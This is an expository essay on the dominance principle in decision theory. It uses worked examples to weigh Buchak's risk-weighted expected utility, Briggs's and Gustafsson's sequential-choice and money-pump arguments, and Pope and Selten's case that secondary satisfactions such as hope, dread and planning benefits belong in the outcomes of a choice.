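# The Dominance Principle and Risk in Context: Is It a Sound Decision Rule?

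## What the dominance principle says and when it applies

The dominance principle is the rule that an agent should not choose an option if another available option does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents should choose among options whose results are uncertain. Mellers, Berretty and Birnbaum (1995), in *Dominance Violations in Judged Prices of Two- and Three-outcome Gambles*, apply the principle to prices, so that improving one prize in a gamble and changing nothing else should raise the price people put on it. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, counts dominance among the least controversial principles of normative decision theory.

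The economist Robin Pope, partly in work with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, disputes the dominance principle. She thinks it is persuasive only when the choice is described abstractly. In a concrete case, she argues, a person has to live with the risk for a while, and the usual list of outcomes omits the hopes, fears and planning costs of that period. Assessing her objection requires being clear about what the principle claims, because it is easy to mistake an objection to a stronger, related principle for an objection to dominance.

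### Dominance state by state

A market trader has to book a pitch for Saturday. Two pitches are available for the same fee, and her takings will depend on the weather.

| | Dry | Showers | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered pitch | £300 | £250 | £100 |
| Open pitch | £300 | £150 | £20 |

Decision theorists call the rows acts, the columns states of the world and the cells outcomes. One act *weakly* statewise dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. It *strictly* statewise dominates the other if its outcome is also better in at least one state. The covered pitch strictly dominates the open one because the two are equally good on a dry day and the covered pitch is better otherwise. Weak dominance supports only the verdict that an act is at least as good as its rival. Strict dominance supports the verdict that it is better, provided the agent thinks the state in which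 it does better could occur, since an advantage in an impossible state doesn't make an act better.

Game theorists often reserve "strict" dominance for an act that does better in every state, and would say that the covered pitch dominates only weakly. "Statewise dominance" without an adjective means the relation in the table, where one act is never worse than the other and is better in at least one state.

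The trader can choose without a weather forecast, which is much of the principle's appeal, but the principle settles few choices. If the open pitch took £400 on a dry day, neither pitch would dominate, and she would have to weigh dry days against wet ones.

The orthodox way to do the weighing is by *expected utility*. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and the agent should prefer the act with the larger sum. Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and her preferences among gambles fix its scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with someone choosing a holiday. She likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If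 Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

Suppose the trader's utility equals her takings in pounds, and she puts the chances of a dry, showery and stormy day at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The covered pitch then has an expected utility of 245 and the improved open pitch 249. With a slightly worse forecast, the covered pitch would have the higher expected utility.

Expected utility never favours a dominated act, provided the states have the same probabilities whichever act the agent chooses. For acts A and B, and states s with probability P(s), the difference between the two sums is

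U(A) − U(B) = Σ P(s) × [u(A(s)) − u(B(s))].

If A statewise dominates B, no bracket is negative and at least one is positive, so A comes out ahead.

### From states to probabilities

Often an agent knows the odds of each result but has no table of states. Take two lotteries:

| | £0 | £50 | £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery P | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Lottery Q | 40% | 30% | 30% |

P gives an 80 per cent chance of at least £50 and a 50 per cent chance of at least £100, while Q gives 60 and 30 per cent. Both are certain to pay at least £0. P therefore has (first-order) *stochastic dominance* over Q, which means that P gives at least as high a probability of reaching every outcome level, and a higher probability of reaching some level.

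One lottery can stochastically dominate another without doing better in every state. Suppose both lotteries use the same draw from ten numbered tickets and pay as follows.

| Ticket | 1–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | £0 | £50 | £50 | £50 | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| Q | £100 | £100 | £50 | £50 | £50 | £0 | £0 |
| Q* | £0 | £0 | £0 | £50 | £50 | £50 | £100 |

On tickets 1 to 3, Q pays more than P, so P does not statewise dominate Q. Q*, in the third row, offers the same prizes as Q with the same probabilities, but assigns them to tickets in the same order as P, with the worst prizes on the lowest tickets.

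The argument for preferring P to Q then has three steps.

1. P statewise dominates Q*. It pays more on tickets 3, 4, 6 and 7 and the same on the rest. So P is better than Q*.
2. Q* and Q have the same probability distribution over outcomes. If options with the same distribution are equally good, Q* is exactly as good as Q.
3. P is better than something exactly as good as Q, so P is better than Q.

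The second step assumes what Russell calls Stochasticism, the view that probabilities capture everything about a risk that is relevant to weighing its outcomes. Someone can accept statewise dominance but reject Stochasticism. For example, two ventures with identical odds and prizes may differ in when the investor learns the result, and she may care a lot about that.

Russell also shows that the derivation can fail at an earlier point. It works whenever outcomes sit on a single numerical scale, because the prizes can then be ordered from worst to best, but some values may not fit such a scale. In his example, a writer choosing between two cafés wants good coffee and a calm room, and treats these as incomparable goods, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. The first café offers both with probability 2/3, but has a 1/3 chance of being shut, which would leave her with neither.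 The second offers a 1/3 chance of both, a 1/3 chance of coffee alone and a 1/3 chance of calm alone. The first café passes the outcome-by-outcome test for stochastic dominance. It has a higher chance of providing both goods (2/3 against 1/3), and the same chance as the second of providing something at least as good as coffee alone, or at least as good as calm alone (2/3 in each case). Yet the writer may sensibly prefer the second café, because the first carries a 1/3 risk of a wasted day and the second carries none.

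Russell repairs the definition by testing sets of outcomes as well as single ones. The chance of getting at least one of the two goods is 2/3 at the first café and 1 at the second, so the first no longer dominates on the repaired definition. Infinite values cause a similar failure. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) also addresses agents who cannot rank every pair of outcomes. Even in ordinary choices, it is harder to assume that all outcomes can be ranked on a single scale when they include months of dread as well as sums of money.

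### Two stronger rules

The statistician Leonard Savage built his 1954 theory of choice around a rule he named the *sure-thing principle*. Under this rule, a preference between two acts should not depend on states in which both give the same outcome. In the table below, E is an event, and X, Y, Z and W are outcomes.

| | E | not E |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

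If the agent finds g at least as good as f, she must find g′ at least as good as f′. In each pair, the acts differ only if E occurs, and then the choice is between X and Y.

The *independence axiom*, or substitution axiom, is the counterpart for lotteries with known odds. It requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leave their ranking unchanged. If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise must be at least as good as one that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The axiom is one of the conditions in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem under which an agent's preferences fit expected utility.

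Both rules ask for more than dominance does. The standard illustration comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a version with one hundred tickets:

| Ticket | 1 | 2–34 | 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| L2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because they would rather have $2400 for certain than run even a small risk of getting nothing. The same people often prefer L3 to L4, where a large risk of getting nothing is unavoidable. L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on tickets 35 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. This pair of preferences breaks the sure-thing principle because the two choices are identical once those tickets are ignored.

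The preferences Allais described do not violate dominance. Neither L1 nor L2 dominates the other, and the same holds for L3 and L4. L1 dominates L3 and L2 dominates L4 state by state, and L1 also dominates L4 stochastically. A person who ranks the lotteries L2, L1, L3, L4, from best to worst, respects all three relations and still has the preferences Allais described.

A toy rule shows that this is no accident of four lotteries. Score each lottery by its average payment plus half its worst possible payment. Replacing a lottery with one that dominates it always raises the average and never lowers the worst payment, so the rule obeys dominance, statewise and stochastic, everywhere. It gives L2 a score of 3600 against 2409 for L1, and L3 a score of 825 against 816 for L4. Those are Allais's preferences, and they violate both the sure-thing principle and independence. (Nobody need think it a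 wise rule. It only has to exist.)

The economist Charles Manski argues that any decision rule that respects weak and stochastic dominance should count as rational, and that expected utility has no special standing among such rules.

Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, direct much of their criticism at the substitution axiom and give an example in which plausible preferences violate it. Even if such an example is convincing, the preferences may still satisfy dominance, which is a weaker rule, so the example needs a separate check before it counts against dominance. A sound counterexample to dominance, however, would also refute expected utility, because expected utility entails dominance.

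### The choice must not influence the state

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, she reasons, studying is wasted effort. If she is going to fail, studying is also wasted effort. Let a pass be worth 10 to her and her free evenings 2:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 10 | 0 |
| Does not study | 12 | 2 |

Not studying, in the second row, beats studying in both columns. Decision theory textbooks use the case as a warning, including Wolfgang Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where the student is delighted to find that not studying is the dominant option. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, she has overlooked the effect of studying on her probability of passing. If she has a 90 per cent chance of passing when she studies and a 40 per cent chance when she does not, studying has an expected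 utility of 9 and not studying has 6.

Her arithmetic within each column was correct, but she compared the rows as if each column had the same probability whichever act she chose. Dominance reasoning therefore requires that the acts not influence which state obtains. A better choice of columns meets this condition here.

| | Passes either way | Passes only if she studies | Fails either way |
|---|---|---|---|
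| Studies | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Does not study | 12 | 2 | 2 |

These states describe how her choice would affect her exam result, and the choice does not change which state holds. Not studying is much worse in the middle column, so it no longer appears to dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy redefines the states in the same way for a smoker deciding whether to quit. Defining them by how long the smoker will live doesn't work, because smoking affects that. Savage's theory would define them by how the smoker's body is disposed to react to smoking.

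Causal and evidential decision theorists can both accept the dominance principle, but they disagree about what kind of influence its condition should exclude. They therefore give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or that box together with a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction was, so two-boxing looks dominant. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, those who take one box can expect $990,000 on average and those who take both can expect $11,000. Causal decision theorists hold that the condition rules out only causal influence. The agent cannot change a prediction already made, so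 they conclude that dominance applies and she should take both boxes. Evidential decision theorists hold that the choice must not even be evidence about the state. Here it is strong evidence, so they conclude that dominance does not apply and she should take only the opaque box.

In challenging dominance, Pope and Selten question the outcomes listed in the cells of the decision table. The independence condition holds on either reading in their examples, a business opportunity and a lottery ticket, because taking the gamble neither causes nor predicts a win.

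### What counts as an outcome

Pope and Selten describe a decision maker who must choose at time 0 whether to take a business opportunity that will bring either a gain or a loss at time 10, with known probabilities. They argue that she also needs to know when she will learn the outcome. They call this moment the *resolution time*, and the period between the choice and the resolution time the *pre-outcome stage*. If she learns at time 1 that she will make a gain, she can take out a loan to finance another opportunity and commit the gain to repaying it. If she learns early of a loss, she can cut her spending gradually.

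This can affect a dominance argument. Suppose two ventures are alike except that the first brings the news at time 1, while the second brings it at time 9 and pays £100 more whatever happens.

| | Succeeds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Early news | £50,000 | −£10,000 |
| Late news | £50,100 | −£9,900 |

The late venture statewise dominates. Now suppose that early news is worth £2,000 to her if the venture succeeds, because of the second opportunity, and £500 if it fails, because of the smoother adjustment.

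| | Succeeds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Early news | £52,000 | −£9,500 |
| Late news | £50,100 | −£9,900 |

The early venture now dominates, even though the odds, the payments and the woman are the same as before. The recommendation has reversed because the second table includes more information. The first table gives a *narrow description*, which lists only final results. The second is a step towards a *full description*, which also includes what the decision maker experiences or can do because of the risk.

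People do not always prefer early news. Pope and Selten also consider a $2 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million. The main benefit of buying it may be the hope of winning, in which case a later draw makes the ticket more attractive. Pope calls such benefits and harms, emotional or material, secondary satisfactions. These and the agent's surroundings are much of what a narrow description leaves out. *Contextual risk* is risk considered together with its concrete setting: the waiting period, the plans that depend on the result, and the other risks the agent bears. For example, a £10,000 loss is a different prospect for someone whose job is also in doubt.

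The definition of dominance doesn't require the narrow list. Russell takes outcomes to be the ways an option might turn out "in whatever respects matter for goodness". Savage's theory makes a similar demand, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a choice between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. If lemonade is better on hot days, "I drink lemonade" is not specific enough as an outcome, and the modeller has to write "I drink lemonade in hot weather". By that standard, the first of the two venture tables was drawn up badly.

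Pope and Selten instead write a choice as a pair, a probability distribution over outcomes and a resolution time, which keeps the date of the news separate from the outcomes. A defender of dominance could easily include the date in each outcome, as in "gain £50,000, having known since time 1". Hope is harder to include because it depends on how likely the win was as well as on when the news comes. A full description of the losing ticket would have to be something like "no prize, after a month of hoping at odds of one in a million". The dispute over dominance depends heavily on whether such a description is a legitimate outcome.

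## The case for dominance as a requirement of rational choice

The simplest argument for dominance is that nothing can be said in favour of a dominated option. If the market trader books the open pitch, she earns no more in any weather than she would have earned under cover. Unlike most people whose gambles turn out badly, she can't point to any way things might have gone in which her choice would have been the better one.

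The argument relies only on a ranking of the results within each column, so its recommendation is the same for a cautious trader and a reckless one. It assumes that every reason for choosing an option comes from what the option leads to in some state, which Pope disputes. If someone could have a reason for choosing a row of the table, and that reason appeared in none of the row's cells, the argument would be incomplete.

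Savage introduced his sure-thing principle with a businessman considering buying a property. The businessman believes the next presidential election matters to how attractive the purchase is. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, then whether he would if he knew the Democrat would, and decides that he would in both cases. He concludes that he should buy now, although he doesn't know who will win.

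The businessman's reasoning resembles the trader's but goes a step further. Each column of her table held a fixed sum. Knowing who won the election would not tell the businessman what the property will be worth, so he is ranking gambles within each column. Statewise dominance applies only to tables like hers. Extending it to columns that still contain risk requires something like the sure-thing principle, and a person can accept the trader's reasoning while doubting the businessman's.

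### Why critics of expected utility keep dominance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Critics who raise these challenges usually accept dominance. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes stochastic dominance as a general principle of choice under uncertainty. Theories of risk aversion are more instructive, because an early way of constructing them violated dominance and their inventors treated this as a fault to repair.

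The early idea was to give each probability a weight, just as expected utility gives each sum of money a utility. Suppose an agent's utility equals the number of pounds she receives, her weight for certainty is 1, and her weight for a probability of 0.1 is 0.15. She can have £120 for certain or a gamble with ten equally likely prizes, from £96 to £105 in steps of £1. The prizes add up to £1,005, so the gamble's value is 0.15 × 1,005 = 150.75, while the value of the certain £120 is 120. She therefore takes the gamble, and whichever prize comes up, she gets at least £15 less than she could have had.

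The mistake arises because the ten weights add up to 1.5. If all ten prizes were exactly £100, they would form a single certain prize with a weight of 1 and a value of 100, so spreading them out by a few pounds raises the value by half. Weights that add up to less than 1 cause the opposite mistake. If her weight for a probability of 0.5 is 0.45, a coin toss between £110 and £112 has a value of 99.9, so she prefers £100 for certain.

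Avoiding both mistakes requires the weights to add up to one whenever the probabilities do. Ten equal chances must then have a weight of 0.1 each, so a chance of 0.3 alongside seven chances of 0.1 must have a weight of 0.3. By the same reasoning, the weight must equal the probability whenever the probability is a fraction.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran into this problem with prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose, and dealt with it by adding an editing stage in which people remove dominated options before evaluating the rest. But editing can produce cyclic preferences. The same agent values a coin toss between £290 and nothing at 0.45 × 290 = 130.5, so she prefers the ten-prize gamble (150.75) to the coin toss, and the coin toss to £120. With editing, she also prefers £120 to the ten-prize gamble.

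In 1982 the economist John Quiggin published a better repair, called "anticipated utility". His theory applies the weights to the chance of getting *at least* a given amount. Wakker, in *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, argues visually that weighting each probability separately seems natural only at first sight and that Quiggin's way is the sound one.

In the ten-prize gamble, the agent is certain of at least £96, so £96 counts in full. She has a 0.9 chance of at least £1 more, a 0.8 chance of at least £2 more, and so on down to a 0.1 chance of the ninth extra pound. If her weighting function squares each probability, the value is

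96 + 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49 + … + 0.01 = 98.85.

The gamble is now worth less than £120, as it should be. Any weighting function that keeps its weights between 0 and 1 would give a value from £96 to £105. The weight on a single prize is the weight on the chance of winning at least that much minus the weight on the chance of winning more. Here it is 0.19 for the worst prize and 0.01 for the best, and the weights on all the prizes always add up to one. *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (2001), which discusses the family of theories that grew from this idea, likewise starts from decision weights that sum to one and assumes stochastic dominance throughout.

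### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of this family as an account of how people may rationally choose. It generalises Quiggin's theory from known odds to an agent's own degrees of belief. Expected utility theory explains preferences by two attitudes, how much the agent wants each outcome and how likely she thinks each state is. Buchak adds a third, how much weight the agent gives to what happens in an act's worse states relative to its better ones, and represents it with a function r that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1.

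Let x₁, …, xₙ be an act's outcomes from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because she gives very little weight to improvements she has only a small chance of getting.

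The formula respects stochastic dominance. Every term after the first is a step up in utility multiplied by r(p), the weight on the chance p of reaching at least that level. If one lottery gives at least as high a chance as another of reaching every level, none of its terms can be smaller. If its chance is higher at some level and r always rises with p, its total is larger.

Buchak calls an agent with r(p) = p² Rhoda, a name taken from an exchange with the philosopher Rachael Briggs. Suppose each pound is worth one unit of utility to Rhoda, and she faces a version of Allais's problem from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. An urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue.

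| | Red | Green | Blue | Expected payment | Value to Rhoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mixed lottery | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 | 1,028 | 987.32 |
| £1,000 ticket | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 | 200 | 40 |
| £1,200 ticket | £0 | £1,200 | £0 | 228 | 43.32 |

The mixed lottery, for example, gives her a 0.99 chance of at least £1,000 and a 0.19 chance of another £200, so its value is 0.9801 × 1,000 + 0.0361 × 200 = 987.32. She prefers the certain £1,000 to the mixed lottery and the £1,200 ticket to the £1,000 ticket. These are Allais's preferences again, and they violate the sure-thing principle. But Rhoda will never take a dominated option in a single choice.

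### When a series of choices leads to a dominated plan

In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) argues that Rhoda's good record doesn't hold up over a series of choices. Preferences that violate the sure-thing principle can lead an agent to adopt a strategy even though another available strategy turns out better in every possible state. Rhoda's urn case shows how this can happen.

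Before she chooses between the certain £1,000 and the mixed lottery, someone offers to give her £5 and tell her whether the ball is red. She may refuse, but she can't take the money without the information.

1. Suppose she accepts and learns that the ball is not red. Twenty balls remain, 19 of them green, so the mixed lottery now gives her a 95 per cent chance of £1,200. Its value to her is 0.9025 × 1,200 = 1,083, and she prefers it to £1,000 for certain.
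2. Suppose she accepts and learns that the ball is red. Both options pay £1,000, and it makes no difference which she takes.
3. Rhoda can foresee all this. To her, accepting the offer amounts to taking the mixed lottery with £5 added, which is worth 992.32.
4. She therefore refuses and takes the certain £1,000.

If she had accepted the £5 and then stuck to the certain £1,000, she would have had £1,005 whichever ball came up. The businessman would find her choice hard to understand. She would be content with the mixed lottery if she knew the ball was red and would prefer it if she knew the ball wasn't, yet she turns it down when she doesn't know.

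Buchak agrees with Briggs that it is irrational to choose a dominated strategy when the better one is available, since the agent then does worse by her own standards. But she replies that Rhoda's better strategy was not available. Paying full price for a baseball ticket is no mistake if you have no discount coupon, even though using a coupon would have been better wherever you sat. Rhoda can accept or refuse the £5 at the first choice, but she cannot settle then what she will do after hearing about the ball, so she can never choose the whole plan at once.

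Briggs replies that Rhoda can accept the £5 and can take the certain £1,000 afterwards. If she can do each when the time comes, the plan is available to her, even though she never chooses all of it at one time.

Who is right depends partly on what an agent is. On what Buchak calls the time-slice view, a person is a series of selves who each decide for themselves, and today's self can influence tomorrow's only as she might influence someone else, by persuasion or incentives. Buchak illustrates this by giving the two choices to two people with Rhoda's preferences. The first decides whether to accept the offer, and the second, who knows about the ball, decides between the options. Each does the best she can given what the other will do, but both would prefer another result they could have reached together. Most theorists call that unfortunate but don't consider either person irrational.

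On the rival view, the agent is the whole person over time, and she can adopt a plan and keep to it. Decision theorists call this *resolute choice*. A resolute Rhoda accepts the £5, takes the certain £1,000 whatever she hears, and avoids the dominated plan. Buchak doesn't settle which view is correct, because either would clear Rhoda of the charge. Buchak admits that her theory rules out a combination some people will want, in which an agent treats her later choices as fixed by her later preferences but is also responsible for how her choices turn out as a whole.

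The time-slice defence looks weaker for Rhoda than it might for someone planning her old age. Her two selves are perhaps a minute apart, and it is odd to treat the second as a stranger who can't be relied on. But resolution would require her to take an option she likes less at the time. Once she hears that the ball isn't red, the certain sum she planned to take is worth only 1,005 to her, while the mixed lottery plus her £5 is worth 1,088.

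Briggs also raises a practical difficulty, using the example of a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Someone who maximises expected utility can value the purchase separately for the case where the yogurt is cursed and the case where it isn't, then combine the two values. Briggs objects that Rhoda can't value one part of the problem without looking at the rest. Buchak shows that she sometimes can. In the example, every cursed result is worse than every uncursed one, so Rhoda can value the two groups separately. She can't do this with "topping" and "no topping", because the results in those groups overlap in rank. Buchak concedes that Rhoda's decisions are harder to simplify.

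### What money-pump arguments add

A *money pump* is a set of offers that leads an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew from the start which offers were coming. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a story set in 1955 about a newly appointed full professor who earns $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to her current post, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and her original post to the associate professorship. The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer.

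*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a similar example to explain a flaw in this story. If the professor knows what the dean has planned, she can buy the first change and stop there, having paid $20 for a post she prefers. A different order of offers prevents this. The dean first asks for $20 to leave her contract alone. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post. If she turns that down, she must choose between the full and the assistant post.

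At the last stage she would choose the assistant post. She foresees this, so she would accept the associate post at the second stage, because she prefers it to the assistant post. She foresees that too, so she pays the $20 at the first stage, because she prefers being a full professor, even with $20 less, to being an associate. She could have become a full professor without paying if she had refused the first two offers and chosen that post at the end. An agent whose preferences are circular because of an editing stage can be exploited in the same way.

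Rhoda's preferences aren't cyclic, so exploiting them takes a longer set-up. Here is Gustafsson's argument against preferences like hers, adapted to her urn. A coin toss will give her the £1,000 ticket on heads and the mixed lottery on tails. After the toss, she may pay £2 to exchange the £1,000 ticket for the £1,200 ticket, or the mixed lottery for the certain £1,000. She would make either exchange, since the first is worth £3.32 to her and the second £12.68.

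Before the toss, however, she can see that the exchanges will not change her odds. With or without them, she has a 50 per cent chance of £1,000, a 9.5 per cent chance of £1,200 and a 40.5 per cent chance of nothing. She also knows that she will spend £2 on them, so if someone now offers to cancel them for £1, she will pay. She is then £1 worse off than if she had refused every offer, however the coin and the ball turn out.

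This result is more embarrassing than Briggs's, because Rhoda now pays money, whereas before she only passed up a gift. It doesn't answer Buchak's reply, though. A defender can still say that the plan to refuse every offer was never open to Rhoda, given what she would want after the toss, or that a resolute Rhoda would have kept to it. Gustafsson assumes that an agent's earlier plans don't affect what it is rational for her to choose later, and he argues separately against resolute choice.

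The method applies to more than the sure-thing principle. Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend three of the four standard axioms of expected utility, including independence, and something close to a money pump to defend the fourth. The money is incidental in all these arguments. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes this point about circular preferences, which lead the agent to choose a dominated strategy.

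Money-pump arguments cannot do much to support dominance itself, because they rely on the assumption that ending up with a dominated plan is a failure, and that is their ground for calling the preferences that lead there faulty. One premise of Gustafsson's case against Allais's preferences is a dominance principle, roughly that one gamble is worse than another if each of its results is a slightly worse version of an equally likely result of the other. He thinks risk-averse people should accept this, and notes that Buchak accepts a stronger principle. Someone who doubted dominance would have no reason to accept the argument, and would also lose one of the main supports for independence.

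### Is someone who pays for certainty being exploited?

Suppose the ten prizes are multiplied by a hundred and become the possible fees for a freelance translator's job. The client will pay her between £9,600 and £10,500 in three months, depending on a word count that nobody will know until then. She can instead choose a fixed fee of £9,500, due on the same day. The uncertain fee dominates in money, but she asks for the fixed one.

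Caution like Rhoda's can't explain the translator's choice. Rhoda would value the uncertain fee at £9,885. An agent so cautious that r is zero for every probability below 1 would consider only the worst case and value the fee at £9,600. No version of Buchak's theory allows a gamble to be worth less than its worst prize, so if money is all that matters to the translator, she has made a mistake.

Suppose instead that a fixed fee lets her sign an office lease straight away, and that this is worth £800 to her. The fixed fee is then worth £10,300 to her, against an average of £10,050 for the uncertain one. A middleman who gives her £9,500 in exchange for the uncertain fee will make at least £100 whatever the word count, as a shopkeeper profits from a sale. But he can't use her as a money pump. If he offers to reverse the deal, she will want more than £250 to give up the fixed fee, whereas the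 professor paid to get back to where she began.

The translator has a defense in Gustafsson's own definitions. He defines a final outcome as a description of everything the agent cares about. A spoiled copy of a prospect must be certain to be worse in some respect she cares about and the same in the others. The fixed fee is worse in money but better for the lease, so it is not a spoiled copy of the uncertain fee. Gustafsson also says that someone who doesn't prefer more money to less can freely lose money without being irrational.

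The benefit she gets need not be material. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* finds nothing incoherent in a desire for predictability, and it retells an example from the economist Mark Machina in which the benefit is fairness. A mother has one treat and two children. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben over giving it to Abbie, but she would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either.

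| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ben | Ben gets it | Ben gets it |
| Toss a coin | Abbie gets it | Ben gets it |

As the table is written, giving the treat to Ben dominates because it does better on heads and equally well on tails. Few people would call the mother irrational. She gives up a slightly better result on heads to give both children a fair chance, and fairness is missing from both cells in the second row.

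Rhoda is in a weaker position when she turns down the £5. She ends up with £1,000 for certain, but the plan she passed over would have given her £1,005 for certain. All she gains by giving up the £5 is protection against her own later choice. That protection may be worth having if she can't trust herself to keep to a plan, but her own preferences created the problem it solves.

A defender of dominance can ask the translator for evidence that certainty benefits her, since otherwise anyone could excuse a bad bargain by claiming to have bought peace of mind. Shortening the wait would test this. If the client could settle the word count within a minute, the lease could wait until then, and the only practical difference would be that the fixed fee is between £100 and £1,000 lower. If she then switches to the uncertain fee, she was paying to know her fee three months earlier. If she still chooses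 £9,500, and a minute's suspense doesn't trouble her, the argument against the open pitch applies fully to her.

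## The case against: satisfactions that depend on the risk itself

The translator who took the lower fixed fee so that she could sign her lease at once gave up money for what Pope calls a *secondary satisfaction*. Pope has argued since the early 1980s that standard theories of choice omit such benefits. Her alternative is the Stages of Knowledge Ahead Theory (SKAT), in which "knowledge ahead" means what a person knows about the future. It is full when the person is certain of a result and limited when the person faces a risk.

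### Primary and secondary satisfactions

A *primary satisfaction* comes from an outcome itself, regardless of how likely the outcome was or when the person learned of it. Pope and Selten give the pleasures of consumption and the state of one's health as examples. A *secondary satisfaction* depends on the probabilities, on when the uncertainty is resolved, or on both. Both terms also cover bad experiences, so a month of dread counts as a negative secondary satisfaction.

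Pope calls these satisfactions "secondary" because they derive from primary ones, not because they matter less. Nobody dreads a result unless something about the result would itself be bad. Some secondary satisfactions are *emotional*, such as hope and fear. Others are *material*, such as inefficient planning or being unable to promise unconditionally to finish a job, and these would affect even someone who never worried.

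SKAT also divides a decision into stages according to what the person knows. *Expected utility versus the changes in knowledge ahead* (Pope, Leitner and Leopold-Wildburger, 2009) applies the theory to insurance. A shopkeeper deciding whether to insure her stock against fire would go through the following stages.

1. In the *pre-decision stage* she has not yet chosen. She looks for policies, decides how to judge them and compares them. Pope and Selten expect her to go back and forth, because comparing options often shows that she needs to specify them more precisely. She may also stop at the first policy that seems good enough.
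2. In the *pre-outcome stage* she has chosen but doesn't know whether there will be a fire. If she didn't insure, she may worry and find it hard to plan, though some people enjoy the thrill.
3. In the *post-outcome stage* she knows. If she was uninsured and unlucky, she may have to put up with ridicule and blame as well as the loss.

The post-outcome stage starts when a person learns the outcome, which may be well before the event itself. Someone who learns in March that he will lose his job in July enters this stage in March. An option with only one possible result has no pre-outcome stage.

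### How a choice gets its value

Pope and Selten build the value of a choice from four kinds of satisfaction. In the table below, p stands for the probabilities at the moment of choice and x for the outcome that occurs.

| | During the wait | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | v₁ | v₂(x) |
| Secondary | w₁(p) | w₂(x, p) |

Only the secondary row depends on p. While waiting, a person may fear a bad outcome less if it is less likely. Afterwards, she may feel more elated by a good outcome if it was unlikely.

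Neither entry for the wait depends on x, because every outcome that is still possible must look the same to her until she learns the result. If one outcome would make her ill next month and another would not, she would learn something about the outcome from her health then, so the resolution time would be earlier than she had supposed.

She has to judge the primary satisfactions first, since she can't hope or fear until she knows which outcomes are good or bad. Then she combines everything into a single value. The simplest way is to add the parts and weight the outcomes by their probabilities:

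U = v₁ + w₁(p) + Σ p(x) × [v₂(x) + w₂(x, p)].

Expected utility, applied to a narrow description, keeps the v terms and drops the w terms.

### Why Pope and Selten leave the rule open

Pope and Selten mention probability weights as one possibility, but they don't recommend them for most decisions. A person might put all the weight on the worst outcome, put all of it on the best, or choose something in between. Pope and Selten deliberately leave every step of the aggregation unspecified, because the right method may vary with the situation and the person.

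Pope and Selten also insist on separating two uses of probability in the formula. Outside the square bracket, p(x) weights each outcome, while inside w₁ and w₂, p describes what the person knows while she waits. They therefore think that theories like Quiggin's, which change the weights but still leave out w₁ and w₂, correct the wrong part of the formula.

When Allais put his two questions to Savage in 1952, Savage gave answers that violate expected utility, and he later explained that he had liked the guarantee of a good result. One way to model this is to put extra weight on the worst outcome. Pope and Selten think he may instead have wanted what certainty would have made possible, such as feeling secure or committing himself fully to a job. This is a guess, since Savage gave no details. He came to regard his answers as a mistake.

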